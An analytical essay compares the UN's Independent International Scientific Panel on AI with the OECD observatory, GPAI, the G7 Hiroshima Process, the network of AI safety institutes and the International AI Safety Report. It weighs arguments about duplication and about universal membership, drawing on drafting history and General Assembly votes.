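# The UN Scientific Panel on AI compared with the OECD, GPAI, the G7 Hiroshima Process and the AI safety institutes

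## The UN Panel and the older bodies: who belongs and what each produces

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess research on artificial intelligence. Several smaller groups of countries were already working on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies, was collecting national AI policies and statistics. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had set up a scheme in which companies report on how they manage AI risks. Nine countries and the European Union had formed a network of the government institutes that test AI models. An international team of scientists had also published a long assessment of AI risks in January 2025.

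UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised "what's been missing – rigorous, independent scientific insight" in a statement on the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That is a strong claim about a field with so many expert groups. Testing it requires first establishing who belongs to each body, who picks its experts, and whether it collects evidence or only assesses evidence collected by others.

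### The terms of resolution 79/325

UN member states decided to create the Panel and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy they adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set the working rules eleven months later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

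Under these rules the 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria, then recommends 40 people, taking into account expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration" but decides whom to recommend. The General Assembly then appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody who works for the UN system may serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from the developing world and the other from a developed country. They can also elect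 as many as three vice-chairs.

The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly gave it no laboratory and no right to inspect companies' models or obtain governments' data. The Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It can set out the evidence on how well a licensing scheme works, for example, but it cannot tell governments to adopt one.

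The resolution's preamble also limits the Panel's work to non-military AI. The Panel's first publication, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It still discussed what non-state groups might do with the same technologies.

Governments can comment on the Panel's work, but the resolution gives them no right to approve its findings. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear members' views, and they present the annual report at the Dialogue. When the Panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, it described its findings as "not subject to UN review or approval" in the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

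The Dialogue is the political counterpart to the Panel. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, and the two co-chairs of each meeting write a summary. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, but the resolution also tasks the co-chairs of the second meeting with consulting governments and reaching "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

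The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff for the Panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to give voluntarily, provided the contributions are public. According to the Preliminary Report, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates a small secretariat, the UN University supplied three people to help with drafting, and agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO lent rapporteurs. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, contributed money or help in kind. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its job without them.

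The Panel's future is also unsettled. The Assembly wrote that it "may" decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue during a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, dates that review to September 2027. The Assembly appointed the present members in February 2026, so the decision could come roughly halfway through their terms. The resolution has no provision for what happens if the Assembly decides nothing.

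### The older bodies

**OECD.AI.** In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted a set of AI principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in 2020 the organisation launched the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) to help governments apply them. The observatory is mainly a collection of data. In its 2026 submission to the Dialogue, the OECD counted more than 2,200 policy initiatives in it, from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. It also has live figures on AI investment and research, and a monitor that uses language models to find and document AI incidents. National officials submit entries to the policy database and OECD staff edit them. For example, a national contact point added the entry for the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) on 18 May 2026, and an OECD analyst revised it nine days later.

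**GPAI.** Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 to bring governments and outside experts together on practical projects. The OECD hosted it from the start, but the two had different members and separate programmes until July 2024, when they merged their AI work under the GPAI name. The merger brought in every OECD member and gave equal standing to six countries from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). The OECD (2024) put the total at 44 at the time. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD's history of the observatory, which brought GPAI to 46 member countries plus the European Union, the figure the OECD gave the UN that spring. Its members include the United States but not China.

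The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out the conditions of entry. A country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show an active record on responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so one objection can keep an applicant out. Ministers set the direction in a Council, and a Plenary that meets twice a year approves the programme of work. The expert community has more than 500 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its working groups produce studies on topics such as AI incidents and computing capacity, and a toolkit for governments writing AI policy is in preparation.

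G7 leaders began the **Hiroshima Process** at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October that year they issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions that range from identifying risks before release to marking AI-generated content. The OECD built a reporting framework around the code and opened it in February 2025. Each company answers a common set of questions about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. The process has no expert panel. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that takes part in the process. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version of the framework, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it.

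In 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that support the G7's Hiroshima Process, and it had 66 countries and regions by March 2026. A parallel community of 38 organisations includes the UN Development Programme and the UN University, so parts of the UN system were connected to the process before the Panel first met.

In November 2024, the government institutes that study and test advanced AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea,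 Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each government staffs its own institute, so the network has no joint procedure for choosing experts. Its members work together on evaluation methods, and they completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to keep results comparable between testers, and how to get a model to perform at its best, since a careless test can underestimate what a model can do.

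The **International AI Safety Report** is an assessment of general-purpose AI that grew out of the summit the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, ahead of that year's AI summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. A second edition followed in 2026. Governments nominate advisers to the report but do not appoint the chair's writing team. The advisory panel consists of nominees from the 30 nations invited to Bletchley and from the UN, the OECD and the European Union, according to a UK government membership notice from July 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report*. The report is the closest counterpart to the UN Panel because its writers, like the Panel, synthesise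 existing research and run no tests of their own for it.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Members | United States and China | Legal basis | Main output | Own evidence or assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 40 individuals from 37 countries | States have no seats; two experts from each country serve | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | Annual report and thematic briefs | Assesses existing research |
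| OECD.AI | Run by the OECD, which has 38 member countries | US yes, China no | OECD programme in support of its 2019 recommendation on AI | Database of policies, statistics and incidents | Gathers its own |
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | US yes, China no | Founding agreement of 2020; New Delhi Declaration of 2024 | Expert studies, projects and policy tools | Both |
| Hiroshima Process | G7 countries and the EU; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group | US yes, China no (G7) | G7 leaders' statement of 2023; voluntary for companies | Code of conduct and company reports | Gathers companies' accounts of themselves |
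| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | US yes, China no | Agreement among the members (2024); no treaty | Shared testing methods | Members run their own tests |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent authors; advisers from 30 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Both attended the 2023 summit | Summit agreement of 2023; no treaty | Periodic scientific report | Assesses existing research |

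The United States belongs to all four bodies that collect data, solicit disclosures or run tests, and China belongs to none of them. Chinese experts do take part in bodies that synthesize existing evidence. Those bodies, including the Panel, depend on the first group for much of their raw material. The OECD, for example, lists its incident monitor and its AI index among the resources that the Panel's Preliminary Report refers to.

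The Panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Fourteen of those countries are outside GPAI: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Russia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, South Africa, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Eight Panel members come from African countries, while GPAI has one African member state, Senegal, and the institutes' network has one, Kenya. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so having a Nigerian scientist on the Panel gives Nigeria no say over the report, although Nigeria does vote in the Assembly that appoints the Panel.

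The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives three reasons for the Panel's "distinct position": the Panel regards the UN as the foremost forum for risks that cross borders, the Panel is the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI, and its mandate is scientific, not political. The second reason is true but only distinguishes the Panel from other parts of the UN, and the third applies equally to the International AI Safety Report. The Panel's claim to a distinct position therefore rests mainly on its tie to the UN, with its worldwide membership, and also on covering a broader range of subjects than the safety report aims to cover.

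### The Preliminary Report

The Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, about three months after its first meeting. The findings cover seven domains: the science of AI and its direction; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and management, governance and reliability. The main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. The Panel adds that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The text represents "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every sentence. Governments discussed it at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent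 International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May. If the timetable holds, the Assembly will have the preliminary report, one full report and any published briefs when it considers whether the Panel should continue.

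## The argument that the Panel duplicates existing work

The complaint that the Panel duplicates existing work comes from business associations and, in more diplomatic words, from the OECD.

In its strongest form, the complaint is that the Panel does a job others were already doing, uses the same experts, and takes money and staff time that the older bodies and the rest of the UN also need. The most visible of the shared experts is Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Each of these claims can be true without the others, since two reports on different subjects can still compete for the same authors. The US government's objection that the UN is exceeding its mandate is a separate charge, because a body can overstep its mandate while doing something nobody has done before.

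### The OECD's inventory of 2024

The best evidence that the Panel's function already existed is a table compiled by the OECD. In late 2023 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, listed fifteen functions that international AI governance might need and invited comments. The OECD (2024) replied the following March with a table listing its own work beside every function.

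The top entry on the UN experts' list was called "scientific assessment", but they described it as a public review of AI policies at least every six months. The OECD pointed to its policy database, which dated from 2018, covered 70 jurisdictions and drew on a survey of national officials every six months. The next entry was horizon scanning, the search for future risks that cross borders. The OECD cited its expert group on AI Futures, set up in 2023 for that purpose. For risk classification, the UN's experts wanted someone to rate current and upcoming AI models on a scale that ended at "untenable". The OECD cited its 2022 framework for classifying AI systems.

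The policy database and the AI Futures group are close matches. The classification framework is a loose match because it helps officials sort AI systems but does not rate particular models. The OECD wrote only that the framework "could be helpful" in setting thresholds. The matches are weaker further down the table. The OECD listed only its AI Futures group's discussions as a match for an emergency response capacity with "off-switches", and it thought that spreading the benefits of AI suited the UN's own expertise.

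The OECD also offered to work with the UN on nine of the fifteen entries. It suggested extending the policy database to UN members not yet in it, possibly under shared branding, and giving the UN Secretariat a place in the AI Futures group. It proposed joint workshops on risk classification and a second version of its incident monitor, built with the UN. The OECD therefore wanted the UN to build on OECD tools rather than stay away. It had an interest in that outcome, but its inventory is accurate enough as a list of what existed.

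The table is outdated as evidence against the Panel because the OECD was responding to a 2023 proposal, and the General Assembly created something different in 2025. By then, "scientific assessment" had changed from a six-monthly review of policies to a yearly synthesis of research. The best match in the table, the policy database, therefore corresponds to a task the Panel does not have.

Some overlap with the OECD could still return. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and the Panel plans a thematic brief on how well they work. That brief would be close to the OECD's regular reviews of national policy.

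The OECD raised duplication again in its 2026 submission to the Dialogue, asking three times in a few pages for the Dialogue to avoid it, without mentioning the Panel. It argued that the Dialogue's value lay in bringing existing definitions, data and expert advice to a wider audience. By then the policy database had roughly doubled from just over 1,000 initiatives in 2024. That growth is a good reason for the UN not to start a rival collection, but it has little bearing on whether governments also need scientists to assess the evidence.

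### GPAI's origin as a climate panel for AI

The plan for an international scientific panel on AI predates the UN's version. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Canada and France published a mandate for it that December. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the IPCC's process in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years.

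The Franco-Canadian panel never did this work. The United States stayed out until May 2020 because it worried that the new body would encourage regulation and slow innovation. GPAI opened the next month, with working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The groups ran projects and wrote studies, but none had the task of regularly assessing the whole state of the science for governments. American reluctance probably explains part of the change. Founders who wanted practical results quickly also had reason to avoid the IPCC's slow procedures.

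GPAI's history weakens the claim that it already does what the Panel does. Its founders had given up the idea of a regular scientific assessment before it opened, and governments did not commission one until the Bletchley summit of 2023. A sceptic could still treat that history as a warning, since GPAI was an earlier attempt at a scientific panel that drifted into project work and became part of the OECD in 2024.

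### Two reports, one chair

That commission produced the International AI Safety Report, which comes closest to duplicating the Panel's work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can perform many tasks). More than 100 experts contributed to it.

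Much more work went into the *International AI Safety Report 2026* than into the Panel's Preliminary Report. According to the safety report's contributor list, its planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025. It came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The Panel wrote its Preliminary Report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Preliminary Report has 58 numbered pages, and the safety report is several times as long.

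The claim that both projects use the same experts is only partly right. Bengio and at least one other Panel member, the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, helped write the safety report. Two people out of 40 is a small overlap, although Bengio leads both projects.

Much of the Panel's material on safety draws on the safety report, which the Panel cites at least seven times and lists twice in its references, as items 10 and 21. The Panel cites it for the "evidence dilemma" in its main warning, and for the finding that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, which leaves assurance of safety dependent on the developers' goodwill. The Panel also relies on it for the judgement that current governance tools are fragmented and concentrated inside companies. Finding these points in both reports therefore does not give a minister two independent assessments.

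What the Panel adds lies mostly outside safety, and it gives benefits as much attention as harms. Some examples from the Preliminary Report:

- In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems in mathematics by 48%, but the students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave guided hints reduced this harm.
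- Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.
- An AI screening programme in India has checked more than 600,000 people for eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved thousands of them from preventable blindness, with the help of a care network that already existed and made sure that patients got treatment.

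The Panel produced none of this evidence. Its contribution is to put such findings in the same document as cyberattacks and loss of control. The safety report overlaps with this work because it also covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. By a rough estimate, three of the Panel's seven domains (the science of AI, security, and governance and reliability) cover topics that the safety report treats in more depth. The other four are mostly new by comparison.

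That breadth is the usual defence of the Panel, but the further the Panel moves from the subjects of the safety report, the more it overlaps with the OECD's work. The OECD has published on these other subjects for years, and its 2024 table lists its own studies of labour markets, health, education, science, public administration and the environment. There are many such studies, from several departments, so a single yearly overview can still save a small ministry a great deal of reading.

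Another common reply is that the Panel assesses evidence rather than collecting it. This distinguishes the Panel well from the OECD's databases and the safety institutes' tests, but not from the International AI Safety Report, which also synthesizes existing evidence.

The two reports have different audiences. The 2026 safety report was timed to inform an AI summit in India later that month, whereas the Panel presents its findings at a Dialogue open to every UN member. Anyone can download either report, but the Dialogue also gives all governments, including those with no adviser on the safety report, a regular chance to question the Panel's co-chairs.

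The Panel gives a less convincing defence of its own. It wrote that other expert assessments are valuable but have a limited geographical mandate, a sectoral perspective or a lack of continuity. The point about geography is fair, but the one about continuity is weak, since the safety report has appeared in some form every year since 2024 and the General Assembly could end the Panel in 2027.

One advantage of having Bengio chair both the Panel's report and the safety report is that they are less likely to contradict each other. During the negotiations, the International Chamber of Commerce warned of "conflicting scientific conclusions" and gave the EU's scientific panel on AI as its example (ICC, 2025). The disadvantages are that neither report is much of a check on the other and that one person has to find time for both.

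### Money, staff and rivalry inside the UN

The Panel also has to find its resources in an organisation whose agencies compete over AI. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN bodies fight over their clashing mandates on digital policy and AI, partly because donations are shrinking. He says they lobby governments to take negotiating positions that favour them, and interpret rules and procedures to suit themselves. This is the account of a participant who represented one side in the negotiations, but he was well placed to see the lobbying.

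He adds that governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support for the Panel and were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The drafting history fits his account. The first full draft of the resolution, which ICC reproduced clause by clause, named that office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as the bodies whose staff would support the Panel. The UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 named none of them. The next version and the final resolution mentioned only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a group of UN agencies.

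In practice, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. The Preliminary Report credits eight of the Office's staff with coordination, fundraising and communications, in addition to its head, Amandeep Singh Gill. Nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. The three people from the UN University who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on matters of substance, to protect its independence. Most of these people belong to organisations with their own AI programmes, so the Panel's work uses staff time that could have gone to those programmes.

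It is hard to tell how large that cost is compared with what the older bodies spend, because the Preliminary Report names the donors but not the amounts they gave. The three governments that donated, Germany, Japan and Spain, also belong to the OECD and GPAI, so the Panel does draw on some of the same public funds. But those governments know the older bodies as members, and they evidently thought the Panel was worth supporting too.

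### How the wording on existing initiatives disappeared

UN member states had anticipated the problem of duplication. In paragraph 56(a) of the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed that the Panel should work by "drawing on existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". The paragraph appears in the ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Resolution 79/325 does not include this phrase, name any body outside the UN or contain a clause against duplication.

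The phrase about the Panel was still in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of the first consultations with governments, dated 28 February. That paper also expected the Dialogue to build on other multilateral and regional processes. The phrase was gone from the first full draft of 19 March, which still encouraged the Dialogue to seek synergies with existing AI initiatives, but only with those "at the United Nations".

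Several groups noticed and asked for changes:

- ICC wanted the resolution to name the OECD and the AI safety institutes as sources whose information the Panel would "synthesize, distil and collate". It also asked for synergies between the Dialogue and bodies outside the UN, such as the OECD and GPAI.
- CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked for the Panel to build on existing research. For the Dialogue, it proposed adding "other relevant fora, as to avoid duplication".
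- The signatories of Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* warned that the Dialogue's broad mandate risked overlapping with existing forums unless governments defined it better.

The negotiators met one of these requests, though the lobbying may not have been the reason. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project on digital governance, reports that the 15 May draft tasked the Panel with "synthesising and analysing existing research". That wording remained in the final resolution. It stops the Panel from running its own studies, which rules out the most wasteful kind of duplication.

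The other requests failed. The June and July drafts do not mention the OECD, GPAI or the safety institutes, and by June even the line about synergies within the UN had gone. The only partial substitute, in the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June and later drafts, is a reference to using "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms". It applies to the Dialogue's discussions of how to build up AI skills and computing power in developing countries, not to the Panel's assessments.

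The drafts contain no explanation for the omission. Oweke recalls that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient, which would explain many missing clauses. Naming the OECD might also have been awkward in a text that needed the support of many non-member countries, although this is a guess.

Legally, the loss is limited, because the resolution refers back to the Compact, where the original commitment still stands. "Existing research" also plainly includes OECD studies and the International AI Safety Report. But reading another body's publications is a weaker form of cooperation than agreeing with it in advance who will study what. The UN General Assembly allowed the Panel to "consult informally with external experts", so its members can call the OECD before they begin a thematic brief, but the resolution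 does not require them to.

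## The argument that only universal membership makes an AI body legitimate

Even if the older bodies already did everything the Panel does, most countries could still object that they had no part in choosing who did the work. The Group of 77 and China (the G77), a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, makes roughly this argument, saying that AI affects everyone, so every state should have a say in governing it. The US government rejects that reasoning. European governments voted for the Panel but mostly talk about its independence rather than its membership.

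### The case for a universal body

When the General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77, said that "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" was key, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. He added that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had kept its main demands, a real part in AI processes and help building AI capacity. In a 2024 press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, the UN put the moral point more bluntly, saying that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say".

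*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, adds a practical argument. The minerals and data behind AI come from all over the world, and companies deploy the same systems in many countries. If only some countries have rules, others may compete by lowering their standards. An incident in one country may also result from a decision made in another.

The moral and practical arguments differ on which countries need to be included. A small state with no AI industry has as good a moral claim to a say as any other, but a safety agreement would work about as well without it. China's absence from such an agreement would matter a great deal. Someone persuaded only by the practical argument could accept a body of perhaps twenty well-chosen countries.

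Governments want to be heard on AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that 128 delegations raised AI in that year's debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

### The count of 118 countries

Supporters of a universal body often cite one number. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 of the 193 UN member states took part in none of them. The seven were:

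- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023), from the first AI safety summit
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024), from the second summit

The advisory body counted a country as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself. The gaps by region were very uneven:

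| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

Seven countries, the members of the G7, were parties to all seven initiatives, and the other 68 were parties to at least one. The figure for full participation means very little, because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could endorse.

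The figure of 118 is sounder, since endorsing any one of the documents was enough to keep a country off the list. But it depends on the advisory body's decision to exclude regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Countries on the list were outside a set of international groups with limited membership, but they may still have taken part in AI governance elsewhere. The figure is also based on endorsements, and a government can endorse a declaration without having had much influence on it.

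The count of 118 countries is also more than two years old, and some of them may have joined an initiative since. The sample leaves out the Hiroshima Process's large Friends Group. Even so, 48 of Africa's 54 countries are missing, and a different choice of initiatives would have to include many more of them before representation looked fair.

The advisory body had some stake in finding a gap, as it went on to recommend a UN panel, a UN policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. However, it wanted the scientific panel to work in partnership with the OECD and GPAI, and did not conclude that the smaller groups should close.

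### The case for smaller groups

The US government set out the opposite view in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the United States would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI that reflects their shared values, but would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

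A serious objection is that the General Assembly gives votes to governments, not to people. If citizens cannot remove their government, its seat at the UN does not give them a say over AI, and the government may want to use AI to watch them. Countries that broadly agree about human rights can also agree on which uses of AI are harmful, and say so without softening their wording for governments that disagree. On this view, GPAI is right to make human rights a condition of entry, even though that keeps some countries out.

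Small groups are also faster. The G7 took about five months from starting the Hiroshima Process to publishing a code of conduct. UN member states took nearly 17 months from agreeing to create the Panel to appointing its members. Governments spent most of that time negotiating with each other. Once appointed, the experts published a report in less than five months.

Like-minded groups leave out countries that also build AI, above all China, and no agreement among the members can change what Chinese developers do. Shared values also do not guarantee that the countries that matter most will join. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries in September 2026 that called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

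Some of the American criticism also does not apply well to the Panel. Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", but the Panel has no power to prescribe policy. The worry makes more sense as a prediction about where UN talks could lead. US diplomats expressed that worry when they voted against a resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

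Lovelace also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". Guterres said that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after an independent review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three reviewers are part of the UN system, so the review was not independent of it. Guterres's description of the procedure also doesn't explain why one candidate was preferred to another.

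### Three votes

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue. The United States could have demanded a recorded vote, as it did at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus on the AI resolution as a sign that the UN could still respond to fast-moving technology.

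The United States asked for a vote on the list of 40 members on 12 February 2026. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with Russia and China. The American position was almost completely isolated, although 72 of the 193 member states did not cast a vote.

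The states that voted yes wanted different things from the Panel, as their speeches in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* show. The G77 and the Europeans also held different views of what makes it legitimate. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked for "fair inclusion of developing countries". China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The British representative also stressed trust in the Panel's independence and rigour, as well as its ability to reflect diverse perspectives.

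A vote in late November 2026 was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report based on an interview with a Russian diplomat, gives 42. The UN's figure is the better one to use.

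The draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a forum for talks on AI and development, excluding military uses. It also covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft has 13 points, one of which says that human rights must be protected throughout the life of an AI system. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said its supporters wanted a digital future without being "dictated to by a handful of states and corporations".

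Most of the recorded objections concerned the text and its timing:

- Ireland, for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also accused Russia of trying to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the real discussions had begun. This was probably a reference to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.
- Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
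- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay voted no as well, but EconoTimes does not report their reasons.

The vote suggests that governments can support a UN body and still disagree sharply about who gets to write the next resolution on it, so these 57 votes should not be read as votes against the Panel. Canada, Norway and Switzerland had joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel in February. Mexico voted for the Russian draft but still asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

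Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. The G77 has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote for a text that Russia presented as a defence of their interests. The right to take part is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send anyone who knows the subject. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

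China is also competing for these countries' support. It presents itself as a defender of a UN-centred system, and it has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate policy and build capacity, particularly in the Global South, as Mills reports. These positions are hard to reconcile because a new organisation has to recruit members one at a time, as GPAI did, and would have no better claim than GPAI to represent the world unless nearly every state joined.

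### No plenary of governments

The Dialogue is universal in that all 193 member states took part in Geneva in July 2026, a first for an international AI forum, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments can also question the Panel. A United Nations (2026) transcript records an informal meeting on 19 June 2026 at which they heard a briefing on it.

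Governments have little power over the Panel itself. The General Assembly appoints the members, but in February it voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine objected to one of the 40 names but could not vote on it separately, so it abstained on the whole list. After that vote, no government has a say in what the Panel writes.

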